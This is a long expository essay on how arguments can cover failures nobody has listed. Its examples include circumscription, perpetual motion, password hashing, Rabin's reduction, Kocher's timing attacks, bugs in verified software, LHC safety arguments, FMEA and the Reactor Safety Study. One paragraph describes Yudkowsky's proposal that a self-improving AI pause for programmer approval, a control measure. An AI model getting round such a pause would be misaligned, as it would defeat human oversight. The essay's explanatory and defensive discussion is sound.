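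The puzzle as printed mentions no obstacles, so an empty list of obstacles fits the stated facts. Because the list also contains nothing that isn't an obstacle, the formula implies that every obstacle is on it, which means there are none. The program also has a common-knowledge rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, so it concludes that the boat can cross.

If we now add the fact that a leak stops the boat from crossing, the empty list no longer fits, because there is at least one obstacle. A list with only the leak does fit, so the program concludes that the leak is the only obstacle and withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross. If someone then reports a sea monster as well, the list with only the leak no longer fits, and the program needs a list with both.

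Ordinary logic doesn't allow this. A proof stays valid when you add another premise, so a new fact can never remove an old conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call reasoning like McCarthy's non-monotonic. Under McCarthy's rule, adding a bridge to the puzzle removes the conclusion that the boat is the only way across.

Someone has to decide what the program should assume to be absent. McCarthy considers the objection that the puzzle doesn't mention oars either, so the program ought to conclude that the boat has none. He avoids this by treating a lack of oars as a possible obstacle, which the program then assumes to be absent. This works only because McCarthy already knew that rowing boats normally have oars. With an unfamiliar machine, it may be much less clear which things to assume are present and which to assume are absent.

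The facts may also allow more than one shortest list. If a program is told only that either the leak or the monster is an obstacle, it can conclude that one of them is the sole obstacle, but not which. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, found a more awkward case. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a turkey called Fred. Suppose a program assumes that as little as possible changes without a reason. The gun may stay loaded and Fred die, but the logic also allows the gun to become mysteriously unloaded during the wait, so that Fred survives. Each story avoids a change that happens in the other, so the assumption does not favor the obvious one. By then McCarthy was working on more flexible versions. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, mostly had programs assume that things are no more abnormal than the facts require.

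### When the assumption is false

All these methods replace an endless list with something short enough to write down, which makes it easier to criticize. Once the astronomer has written that the total force equals the gravitational force, a critic can ask about the force from sunlight, and both of them know what would make her wrong. They could not have this discussion about an unfinished list.

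But stating an assumption well doesn't make it true. McCarthy said that a conclusion reached by circumscription is correct only if one has taken all the relevant facts into account. He thought people could treat circumscription as a rule of inference in puzzles, where by convention nothing relevant has been left out. Someone at a real river should treat the result as a conjecture. If nobody has inspected the boat, the program will conclude that it is sound even if there is a hole in the bottom.

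Hempel's magnets show how the same assumption can be safe in one situation and false in another. Suppose a teacher hangs two small bar magnets 10 centimetres apart, one due east of the other. Each might produce a field at the other about ten times as strong as the horizontal part of the Earth's field, so they settle almost in a straight line. She assumes that only the magnets affect each other, and she gets the right answer. Then she moves them 30 centimetres apart. A magnet's field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so each magnet's field at the other is now about a 27th as strong, and the Earth's field is stronger. Both magnets turn to point roughly north, side by side. The Earth's field was present in both cases, and she could have found it by hanging up one magnet on its own.

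## How can an argument cover failures nobody has thought of?

Hempel's equation for two stars excluded every unlisted force at once, because in Newton's theory all forces affect motion through one quantity. People have found similar arguments about machines, secret codes, software and a particle collider. Each argument covers every failure of a particular kind, including those nobody has imagined, as long as a few premises are true.

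### Perpetual motion

Inventors have proposed perpetual motion machines for centuries. One popular design is a wheel with weights on hinged arms. The arms swing outward on the falling side, so each weight has more leverage there than on the rising side. The wheel is supposed to turn forever and drive a millstone too. It stops because there are always more weights on the rising side. A critic who refuted such designs one at a time would have to find a new mistake whenever somebody added a magnet or a siphon.

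Conservation of energy makes this unnecessary. For any machine, over any period,

energy in = energy out + increase in stored energy

If the wheel returns to its starting position at its starting speed, it stores as much energy as before, so the last term is zero. Any energy it gave the millstone must therefore have come from outside. This holds for anything that returns to its starting state, so the critic doesn't have to look inside the machine.

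But the critic's argument holds only if she has counted all the energy coming in. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox built a clock that nobody had to wind. Changes in air pressure powered it by moving a large quantity of mercury. Someone who saw no winding mechanism and predicted that the clock would soon stop would have been wrong, even though the clock did not violate conservation of energy.

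### Seven hidden keys

In computer security, an intelligent attacker may be looking for the failure that the designer missed. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, explains why this matters using the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of data. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.) The program can receive about 10^2400 different inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs per second, nobody would hit one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may be able to work one out. Years of trouble-free use are therefore weak evidence that a program will resist attack.

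Coral's main example is a computer that checks passwords. A programmer who worries that somebody will read the password file might put it in a protected part of the disk, then encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. Yudkowsky calls this "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. But the computer must still be able to recover the passwords to check them, so an attacker may find a way to make it do that.

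A better solution is for the computer to store only a hash of each password. A one-way hash function turns a password into a string of characters, and is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets only hashes, which the computer won't accept as passwords. This is true however the thief got the file, whether through a software bug, a bribed technician or a lost backup disk, because the design no longer relies on the file staying secret.

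Amber thinks that hiding a key is much the same kind of measure, so Coral asks her why she doesn't hide seven. Suppose a thief has an independent 1 in 10 chance of finding each key. The thief's chance of finding all seven is then 1 in 10 million. But suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the thief can read the whole disk directly, which would reveal every key at once. The thief's real chance is then at least 1 in 100, and hiding another ten keys would hardly change it. Hiding more keys might even help the thief, since the code that hides an extra key may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

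Hashing relies on assumptions too. Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash function has a secret flaw. She would also add a different random string to each password before hashing it, so that a thief can't test one guess against every account at once. She admits that an attacker might read a password from the computer's memory just after someone has typed it. She prefers to make few assumptions, but cares more about whether they are true.

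Coral advises designers to write down the facts that make a system secure, without using words such as "fail" or "enough". Instead of "nobody can guess the password", they might write that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Other people can check these claims. A password with 50 bits of entropy is as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses, which have about 1.1 quadrillion possible results, so a trillion guesses would find it about once in 1,100 attacks.

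Coral suggests three smaller claims to support the figure of a trillion: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, an attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together these allow about 780 billion guesses, which is under a trillion. But they describe someone guessing at the login screen. A thief who has stolen the hashes can test guesses on her own computer. At a billion a second, she would make a trillion guesses in 17 minutes and try all 1.1 quadrillion in 13 days. Designers can reduce this problem with deliberately slow hash functions. The designer used hashes in case somebody stole the file, but the limit on guesses no longer applies then. This gap would have been hard to notice if the claim had only been that nobody can guess the password.

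Yudkowsky wants AI designers to reason in the same way. When someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve itself very quickly, he replied that designers shouldn't have to guess the speed. Instead, the system should measure its own improvement and pause after a fixed amount until a programmer approves. This replaces the assumption about speed with the assumption that the measurement and the pausing mechanism work. He accepts that they might not, but still prefers that problem to having to guess the speed.

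Amber objects that hashing is just a cleverer idea than hiding keys, so the two ways of thinking differ only in degree. Coral replies that the boundary may be fuzzy, but the ideas seem to come from different kinds of thinking, and some people may never learn the deeper kind. A reader who had taken a security course sided with Amber in the comments on the dialogue. The exam marks in that class had a single peak, whereas one might expect two if people either had the talent or lacked it. One class is weak evidence, but Yudkowsky offers little evidence for an innate talent either. Even if the skill comes in degrees, the designs depend on different assumptions, because hashing still offers protection when someone can read the disk and hiding keys doesn't.

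Removing assumptions also limits what a system can do. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral compares OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, with the more popular Ubuntu. She says OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu does, because its developers couldn't review that much code or keep that many assumptions in mind.

### Turning an attacker into a factoring machine

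Cryptographers can sometimes prove that any successful attack of a certain kind would also solve a problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice. A scheme that the computer scientist Michael Rabin published in 1979 has an unusually simple proof of this type, based on factoring. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but if each has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

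The owner of the scheme chooses two primes, *p* and *q*, keeps them secret, and publishes their product *n*. To send her a message, written as a number *m*, someone squares it, divides by *n*, and sends the remainder:

*c* = *m*² mod *n*

The owner can recover *m* from *c* because she knows *p* and *q*. To read the message, an eavesdropper must find a square root of *c* without them.

Suppose that an attacker has a method for doing this. We don't know how it works, but we can use it to factor *n*:

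1. Pick a random number *r* and calculate *c* = *r*² mod *n*.
2. Give *n* and *c* to the attacker, who returns a number *s* whose square also leaves the remainder *c*.
3. Almost every such *c* has four square roots: *r*, *n* − *r*, and another pair. The attacker cannot tell which one we started from, so there is an even chance that *s* belongs to the other pair.
4. If it does, then *n* divides *s*² − *r*², which equals (*s* − *r*)(*s* + *r*), but *n* does not divide either bracket alone. One bracket must therefore contain *p* and the other *q*. The greatest common divisor of *s* − *r* and *n*, which is quick to calculate, is one of the two primes.
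5. If *s* is *r* or *n* − *r*, start again with a new *r*. The chance of 20 such failures in a row is less than one in a million.

For example, let *n* be 77 and *r* be 10. The square of 10 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the attacker returns 45, we subtract 10 to get 35. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, so 77 factors as 7 × 11.

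An efficient attack would therefore give us an efficient way to factor. If there is no efficient way to factor, there is no efficient attack, including attacks nobody has invented, because the proof does not depend on how the attacker finds the root. Cryptographers call such a proof a reduction.

The proof assumes that factoring is hard, but nobody has proved this, and a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly. The proof also assumes that messages are random numbers, while real messages may be easy to guess. If an eavesdropper knows that the message is either "yes" or "no", she can square both and see which one matches *c*, without finding any square roots.

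The third premise is that the attacker has only *n* and *c*. Suppose she can also persuade the owner to decrypt numbers for her. She picks *r*, sends its square, and receives a square root *s*. Half the time, she can then factor *n* as in step 4 and read every message. So the steps that prove the scheme secure against an eavesdropper also show how to break it with the owner's help. Cryptographers now usually want proofs that hold even when the attacker can request decryptions.

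### Attacks with a stopwatch

Even in those proofs, the attacker usually receives only numbers. A real computer also takes time to calculate them, and in 1996 the American cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that measuring this time could be enough to reveal a secret key. His *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* described attacks on several of the best-known systems of the day.

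In Diffie-Hellman and RSA, a computer raises a number *y* to a secret power *x* and takes the remainder after dividing by *n*. A simple program goes through the binary digits of *x* in order. If a digit is 1, the program multiplies its running result by *y*. In either case, it then squares the result. Multiplication times vary slightly with the numbers involved.

The attacker knows *n*, a series of values of *y*, and how long the computer took for each. Once she has found the first few digits of *x*, she can repeat the program's work up to that point. For both possible values of the next digit, she then works out how long that step would have taken with each *y* and subtracts this from the measured total. The remaining times vary less if she has guessed correctly, because she has removed a real source of variation, and more if she has guessed wrongly. A mistake soon becomes obvious, because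 no later guess reduces the variation, and she can go back and correct it.

Kocher tested this on a 120-megahertz Pentium computer. Each full calculation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 235 millionths of a second. He estimated that with 250 timings, the correct guess for an early part of the key would beat a wrong one 84 percent of the time. In his test it did in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88.5 percent. (He describes 20 groups of timings at 127 positions, which should make 2,540 comparisons and a success rate of 85 percent, so one of his figures may be a mistake.) He tested individual steps and did not recover a whole key, but the method is still a serious threat because it is usually right and can detect its own errors.

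The attacker never has to solve the hard problem. A reduction is about a mathematical function, which has an input and an output but no running time, so the reduction does not cover this attack.

Adding random delays does not help much. In Kocher's example, an attack needs 1,000 timings when their standard deviation is 10 milliseconds. Random delays with a standard deviation of one second would raise this to 10 million, which he still considered too few to be safe. Making every calculation take the same time is better in principle but difficult, because software tools and the computer's memory can introduce unintended timing differences.

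Kocher recommended a technique called blinding, in which the computer multiplies *y* by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the answer afterwards. The times still vary, but as with hashing, the information is of little use to the attacker, because she no longer knows which numbers the times belong to. Kocher did not claim that blinding provably prevents timing attacks, since a maliciously designed program could still reveal the key through its timings.

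He also warned that any channel that can carry information out of a secure area is a potential risk. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000) developed this into a general notion of side-channel attacks, which use data from the way a cipher runs. It demonstrated attacks on three more ciphers, one using timing, one using a processor flag, and one using the Hamming weight of data, which is the number of 1s in it. The term "side channel" covers a whole class of failures, but naming the class does not limit how much a device leaks. Cryptographers have since proved some schemes secure even if a limited amount of information escapes, but someone then has to check that the actual device stays within that limit.

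### Bugs in verified software

Programmers can also prove that a program meets its specification, which is called formal verification. Another program checks every step of the proof. Unlike a test, the proof covers every input.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate, for example by keeping copies of the same data so that it survives if one crashes. The researchers read the code, tested the systems with a tool that imitated awkward conditions such as duplicated network messages and interrupted disk writes, and checked whether bugs from one system appeared in the others. They found 16 bugs.

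| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data |
| The specification | 2 | The researchers switched off IronFleet's protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification |
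| The verification tools | 3 | If the program that checks proofs crashed, an IronFleet tool reported success, even for a program that asserted something false |

The third example actually happened, because the developers had packaged the proof checker with incompatible files that made it crash. IronFleet's developers disputed the second example, saying they had known their specification did not cover repeated requests and that it did not need to.

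One crash in Verdi came from code generated from a verified program. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of memory. The proof showed that the function would give the right list, but it didn't account for the size of the memory.

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on their data, over more than eight months and found none. They also sorted a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 were protocol bugs. This is fair evidence that verification works on the part it covers. But protocol bugs made up only about 2 percent of the reports, so perfect protocols would have prevented few of the reported bugs. Most were in data storage and management tools.

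The researchers warn against comparing the number of bugs in the two groups, because the verified systems were small research prototypes and the two groups were searched for bugs in different ways. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list about system safety, Jones (2017) also argued that the proper comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, to see which technique makes software most reliable for the same resources, but the study doesn't provide that comparison.

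The proofs did make the remaining bugs easier to find. Nearly all of them were in places where verified code interacted with something else, and those parts were usually only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at these places, and the tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. But they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so the tests might do worse on a new system.

Stronger evidence comes from compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions, and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202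 in LLVM, two leading open-source compilers.

They also tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. Six bugs made it silently produce wrong code, all in the front end, an unverified part that processes the program first. For example, one compiled program evaluated "−1 ≤ 1" as false. Two other bugs arose because the developers' model of a processor left out a limit. One instruction could hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, and CompCert gave it −44,432. The next program in the chain rejected the number, as the developers had assumed it would.

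Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which makes programs run faster, though all the other compilers had bugs there. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly because of their reports. The researchers then found no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011, after about six years of processor time. This is impressive because Csmith had made every other compiler they tested produce wrong code. It is also a fair test of the proof, since they had designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in the middle stage. But Csmith did not generate programs with text strings, recursion or numbers with decimal points, so the result is little evidence of how well CompCert handles them.

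### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

When CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, some people feared its collisions might destroy the Earth. Nobody could list everything the collisions might produce. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing collisions of at least the same energy for billions of years.

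Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a report for CERN, estimated how many cosmic rays have hit the Earth with enough energy to match two LHC protons meeting head-on. This takes about 10^17 electronvolts, and roughly one such ray lands on each square kilometre of the Earth every half hour. That makes more than 3 × 10^22 since the Earth formed. The physicists expected about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors, so cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun.

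This argument covers any danger that depends only on the energy of the collision, whatever the mechanism. One such danger was that a collision might create a bubble of vacuum with lower energy than ours, which would expand and destroy everything in its path, however it began. Ellis and colleagues argue that if collisions could create such bubbles, cosmic rays would have started them long ago, and they would by now have consumed large parts of the visible universe. A sceptic could reply that only people in a region without a bubble would be there to discuss it, so their survival is weaker evidence than it seems. This objection has much less force for dangers that would have destroyed a distant star, because astronomers would have survived to notice.

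The argument needs more premises for microscopic black holes, which the LHC could produce if some speculative theories were right. Protons in the LHC collide head-on, so a black hole made there might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything heavy that it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. A black hole made this way might pass through the Earth, in which case the Earth's survival would not be evidence that a slow one is harmless.

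Physicists expect such black holes to disappear almost at once, through a process that Stephen Hawking predicted but nobody has directly observed. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, did not rely on this prediction and asked what would happen if the black holes were stable. Most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged particles. Physicists understand well how matter slows charged objects, and the process does not depend on what is inside them. The Earth would stop a charged black hole with a mass of up to about half the LHC's maximum collision energy, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Since both are still here, charged black holes are not a danger.

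A stable black hole with no charge would be harder to rule out. It would interact with matter only through gravity, and even the Sun might not stop it. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole could lose its charge without also decaying, but they considered the possibility anyway.

In the theories concerned, space has extra dimensions, and gravity is much stronger than usual below a certain distance, called the crossover radius. Nobody knew this distance, so Giddings and Mangano considered two cases. If it is less than about 20 nanometres, roughly the width of a hundred atoms, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to do harm before the Sun died. If it is larger, the black hole might grow faster. But black holes would then also have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, which can stop even neutral black holes. Astronomers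 observe white dwarfs that are at least a billion years old, which rules out any crossover radius above about 1.5 nanometres. The safe range and the excluded range overlap, leaving no crossover radius at which an LHC black hole would be dangerous.

Giddings and Mangano did not need to know what happens inside a black hole. To grow large, a black hole has to draw in matter from distances much greater than its own size, where all it does is attract and swallow matter under laws that physicists have tested thoroughly. Where Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they assumed the worst case, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star.

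They still needed to know that enough high-energy cosmic rays hit the stars, that the stars were dense enough to stop the black holes, and that astronomers were right about the stars' ages. Some cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, which share their energy among many particles, so each collision is weaker. Giddings and Mangano therefore assumed that most of the rays were heavy nuclei, although the evidence increasingly pointed to protons. Magnetic fields can also slow cosmic rays before they reach the surface. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the collider, explains that this weakened the argument from neutron stars, which are even denser than white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano identified eight white dwarfs with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. Although the argument began with every cosmic ray in the universe, it came to depend largely on these eight stars, at least for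 stable, neutral black holes.

Mangano worked at CERN and co-wrote its safety report, which relies on his paper with Giddings, so the report is not an independent check on that paper.

Ellis and colleagues used another kind of argument about strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the usual kinds, and they might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) reports a flaw in an earlier cosmic-ray argument about strangelets, made for the American collider RHIC. By 2008 physicists also had data from RHIC itself, and the particles it produced fitted a simple model based on temperature and the density of protons and neutrons. According to that model, the LHC would produce fewer strangelets than RHIC, if either produced any. This argument extrapolates from one machine to another, and it doesn't cover any way of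 making strangelets to which the model doesn't apply.

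## What is an incomplete list of failure modes good for?

Most machines have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument. Their parts do different jobs and fail in different ways, so engineers list the failure modes they can think of, knowing that the list will have gaps. The best test of such a list came after a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors. Less than four years later, a reactor partly melted, and people could check what the study had included.

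### How engineers make the lists

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a machine or procedure part by part and writes down how each part could fail, what might cause the failure, and what would happen next. They usually then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the highest numbers first.

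Multiplying the scores can produce odd rankings. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British centre. Coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily scored 5 × 8 × 10 = 400, while overriding a failed check of the radiation dose scored 9 × 4 × 10 = 360. The coaching ranked higher, although a wrong dose is much more serious. A second ranking, by severity first, reversed the order.

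The scores are also uncertain. For 17 of the 34 failure modes on the first list, staff members' scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and therapists gave significantly different detection scores to 44 percent of the failure modes. The physicists had designed many of the checks, which may be why they judged them differently.

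Chemical engineers often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team takes a drawing of the plant, chooses a section of pipe, and states what should happen there, such as ten litres of coolant flowing through it each second. They combine guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with flow, temperature and pressure. "Reverse flow" might lead someone to ask whether hot liquid could run back into the storage tank if the pump stopped. The team records the causes and consequences of each deviation, and any existing protection. This can reveal problems that occur when no part is broken, such as an operator opening the right valve at the wrong time.

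To make a fault tree, engineers start with one bad outcome and work backwards to its causes. They connect the causes with AND gates, where every cause is necessary, and OR gates, where any one is enough. If they know how likely each cause is, they can calculate the chance of the outcome. An event tree goes the other way, from a single starting event, such as a burst pipe, to everything that might follow.

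### Two pumps and a missing cause

Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps that draw water from the same tank, and either pump is enough. Each time the reactor needs them, each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the tank is empty. The fault tree for "no cooling water" has an OR gate at the top, since an empty tank is enough on its own. Below it, an AND gate joins the two pumps:

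chance of no water ≈ (1/100 × 1/100) + 1/100,000 = 11/100,000

This is about 1 in 9,100.

As with the seven hidden keys, this multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose one in ten of each pump's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic who fits the same wrong part to each. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Each pump still fails 1 time in 100, so its own record looks the same, but the shared cause alone disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000.

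The table shows the chance of having no water, and what happens if the engineers add a third pump that the same mechanic maintains.

| | Without the common cause | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 920 |
| Three pumps | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 990 |

The omission makes the system look ten times safer than it is. It also makes a third pump look like an excellent purchase, when the money would be much better spent on a second mechanic.

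### How much do the lists miss?

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared FMEAs with what happened in a British hospital trust. Two teams of staff each analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can harm patients if the dose is wrong. The researchers watched staff at work, showed the results to other health professionals, and looked at the trust's database of reported incidents. The teams had described the process accurately, but the other professionals thought of failures that the teams had not listed. The teams had also left out missed doses, the most common failure in the database. Missed doses must have been familiar to people who worked on the wards, unlike an obscure possibility such as McCarthy's sea monster.

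Other studies can only compare a list with a later version of itself. At the British lung radiotherapy centre, staff met to discuss one person's list of 34 failure modes, removed two and added four. The first list therefore contained 32 of the final 36, or 89 percent. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, a group from several institutions began with 46 failure modes and cut them to 37 by removing duplicates. They then read the literature and added concerns they had missed, which brought the total to 63. The 37 entries were therefore at most 59 percent of the final number, though some of the increase may have come from splitting entries. Both percentages probably overstate how complete the first lists were, because nobody knows what the final lists left out.

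*A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* makes the much bolder claim that FMEA is highly capable of finding "all potential failure modes". Staff at one unit listed 378 failure modes, and staff at another listed 184. The units were in different hospitals, so the lists should differ somewhat, but it is hard to believe that one unit had only about half as many ways to fail. There was also no independent list to check either one against.

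Lists of failure modes are often incomplete because people run out of time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff at a children's hospital proposed 19 analyses and completed 8, and lack of time stopped 7 of the others. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* reports that in short sessions, staff mainly listed common failures they already met in their routine work. A team with several years and a large budget, such as one at a nuclear plant, should do better.

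### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators first tried to do without a list. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a rule that a committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed in the late 1940s:

exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts)

Under the committee's rule, nobody could live within a certain distance of a reactor, and the distance increased with the reactor's power. The committee knew so little that they thought the rule had to apply whatever might go wrong inside the reactor. A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington State, needed five miles. Hanford was huge and isolated, but the circles around some reactors still extended beyond its borders. By the same rule, a modern power reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would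 need 17 miles.

General Electric ran Hanford, and in 1953 its head of statistics there suggested that a disaster would be the last step in a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. If engineers could work out the chance of each step, they could combine these to estimate the chance of a disaster. The company tried this but gave up after eight months, partly because its staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure. Regulators instead told designers to protect reactors against a set of "credible" accidents, which included losing the outside power supply but not being hit by a meteor.

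In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, tried again. Its adviser Stephen Hanauer was persuaded but uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he asked, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led more than 50 people on the work for three years. The NRC published the final Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, in October 1975. WASH-1400 used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

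Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the NRC appointed a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted that no fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead whether the study had missed anything that would at least double the overall risk. No such accident had come to light in the three years since the study appeared, and some members thought any omissions would raise the estimate by a small factor at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use this method on something as complex as a nuclear plant and be confident that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show.

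The panel was not convinced that the study should have treated fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people as negligible. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment, but the operators improvised and kept the reactors safe. The study had left out this kind of improvisation as well as some of the ways accidents start, so the panel could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low.

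The reviewers were certain that the study understated its uncertainty. According to the study, the true figure should be within a factor of five of its estimate, between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. One reason for doubt was its treatment of common causes. For example, it estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the reactor and shut it down. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion times. If 1 percent of single failures have a cause that affects all three, they fail together once in a million times. The study took the square root of the product of these two probabilities, which gave one in a billion.

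Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two probabilities would have been one in two million, which is 500 times higher. There was also some real evidence about the shutdown system as a whole. Staff testing an American-designed reactor in Germany had found that its shutdown system did not work. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), the panel calculated a failure rate four to five times higher than the study's.

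The study also extrapolated from two reactors, which it analysed in detail, to about 100. One of the two had an automatic pump cut-off that made a core melt ten times less likely if the reactor failed to shut down after a disturbance. Many of the other reactors lacked this device in 1975, and some still lacked it three years later.

Even so, the panel thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The NRC instead told its staff to be cautious. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) says this kind of risk assessment was then dead "for two months".

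### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started as they should have, but the operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system, and reduced the flow from the pumps. About half of the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

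The Reactor Safety Study identified small coolant leaks and human error as important causes of core melts, and it included relief valves that fail to close. Many regulators were more worried about a large pipe breaking suddenly. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Lewis panel complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks and operators' mistakes. The list was good enough to show where to look, but the NRC had not made enough use of it.

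But the study did not predict what the operators would do. It mostly covered people who forget a step or leave a valve in the wrong position. It did not estimate how likely trained operators were to misunderstand an accident and deliberately turn down a working safety system. The list included "human error" as a class, but nobody had put a reliable limit on everything in that class.

There had also been a warning in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor by the same manufacturer, and operators there turned down the emergency cooling too. The reactor was at only 9 percent of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was undamaged. A list can grow from experience only if someone notices what the experience means, and a year later Lewis and colleagues wrote that nobody had recognised any early signs of a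 major accident the study had missed, except possibly Browns Ferry.

### How many meltdowns should there have been?

The world's power reactors have operated for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, that should have produced about one core melt, but there have been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, at the pessimistic end of the study's range.

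But the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause, a tsunami that flooded the emergency power supplies. If we count accidents rather than reactors, there have been three, or about 1 in 6,700 reactor-years, which is well within the range. If accidents occurred independently at the study's rate, there would be about an 8 percent chance of three or more, so the record suggests that the estimate was too low but doesn't prove it. Counting accidents is better for estimating how often a country will face a nuclear emergency, while counting reactors is more useful to the owner of a single reactor, who wants to know how often reactors melt down.

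People also disagree about which reactors belong in the calculation. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design very unlike the two in the study. Excluding it would lower the accident count, but we would also have to exclude the years that similar reactors have operated. Adding early reactors in which only a little fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the count. The United States alone has had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one in that time was about 22 percent, so the American record is poor evidence against the estimate. Engineers also changed their reactors after each accident, so a long-run average may overstate the risk today.

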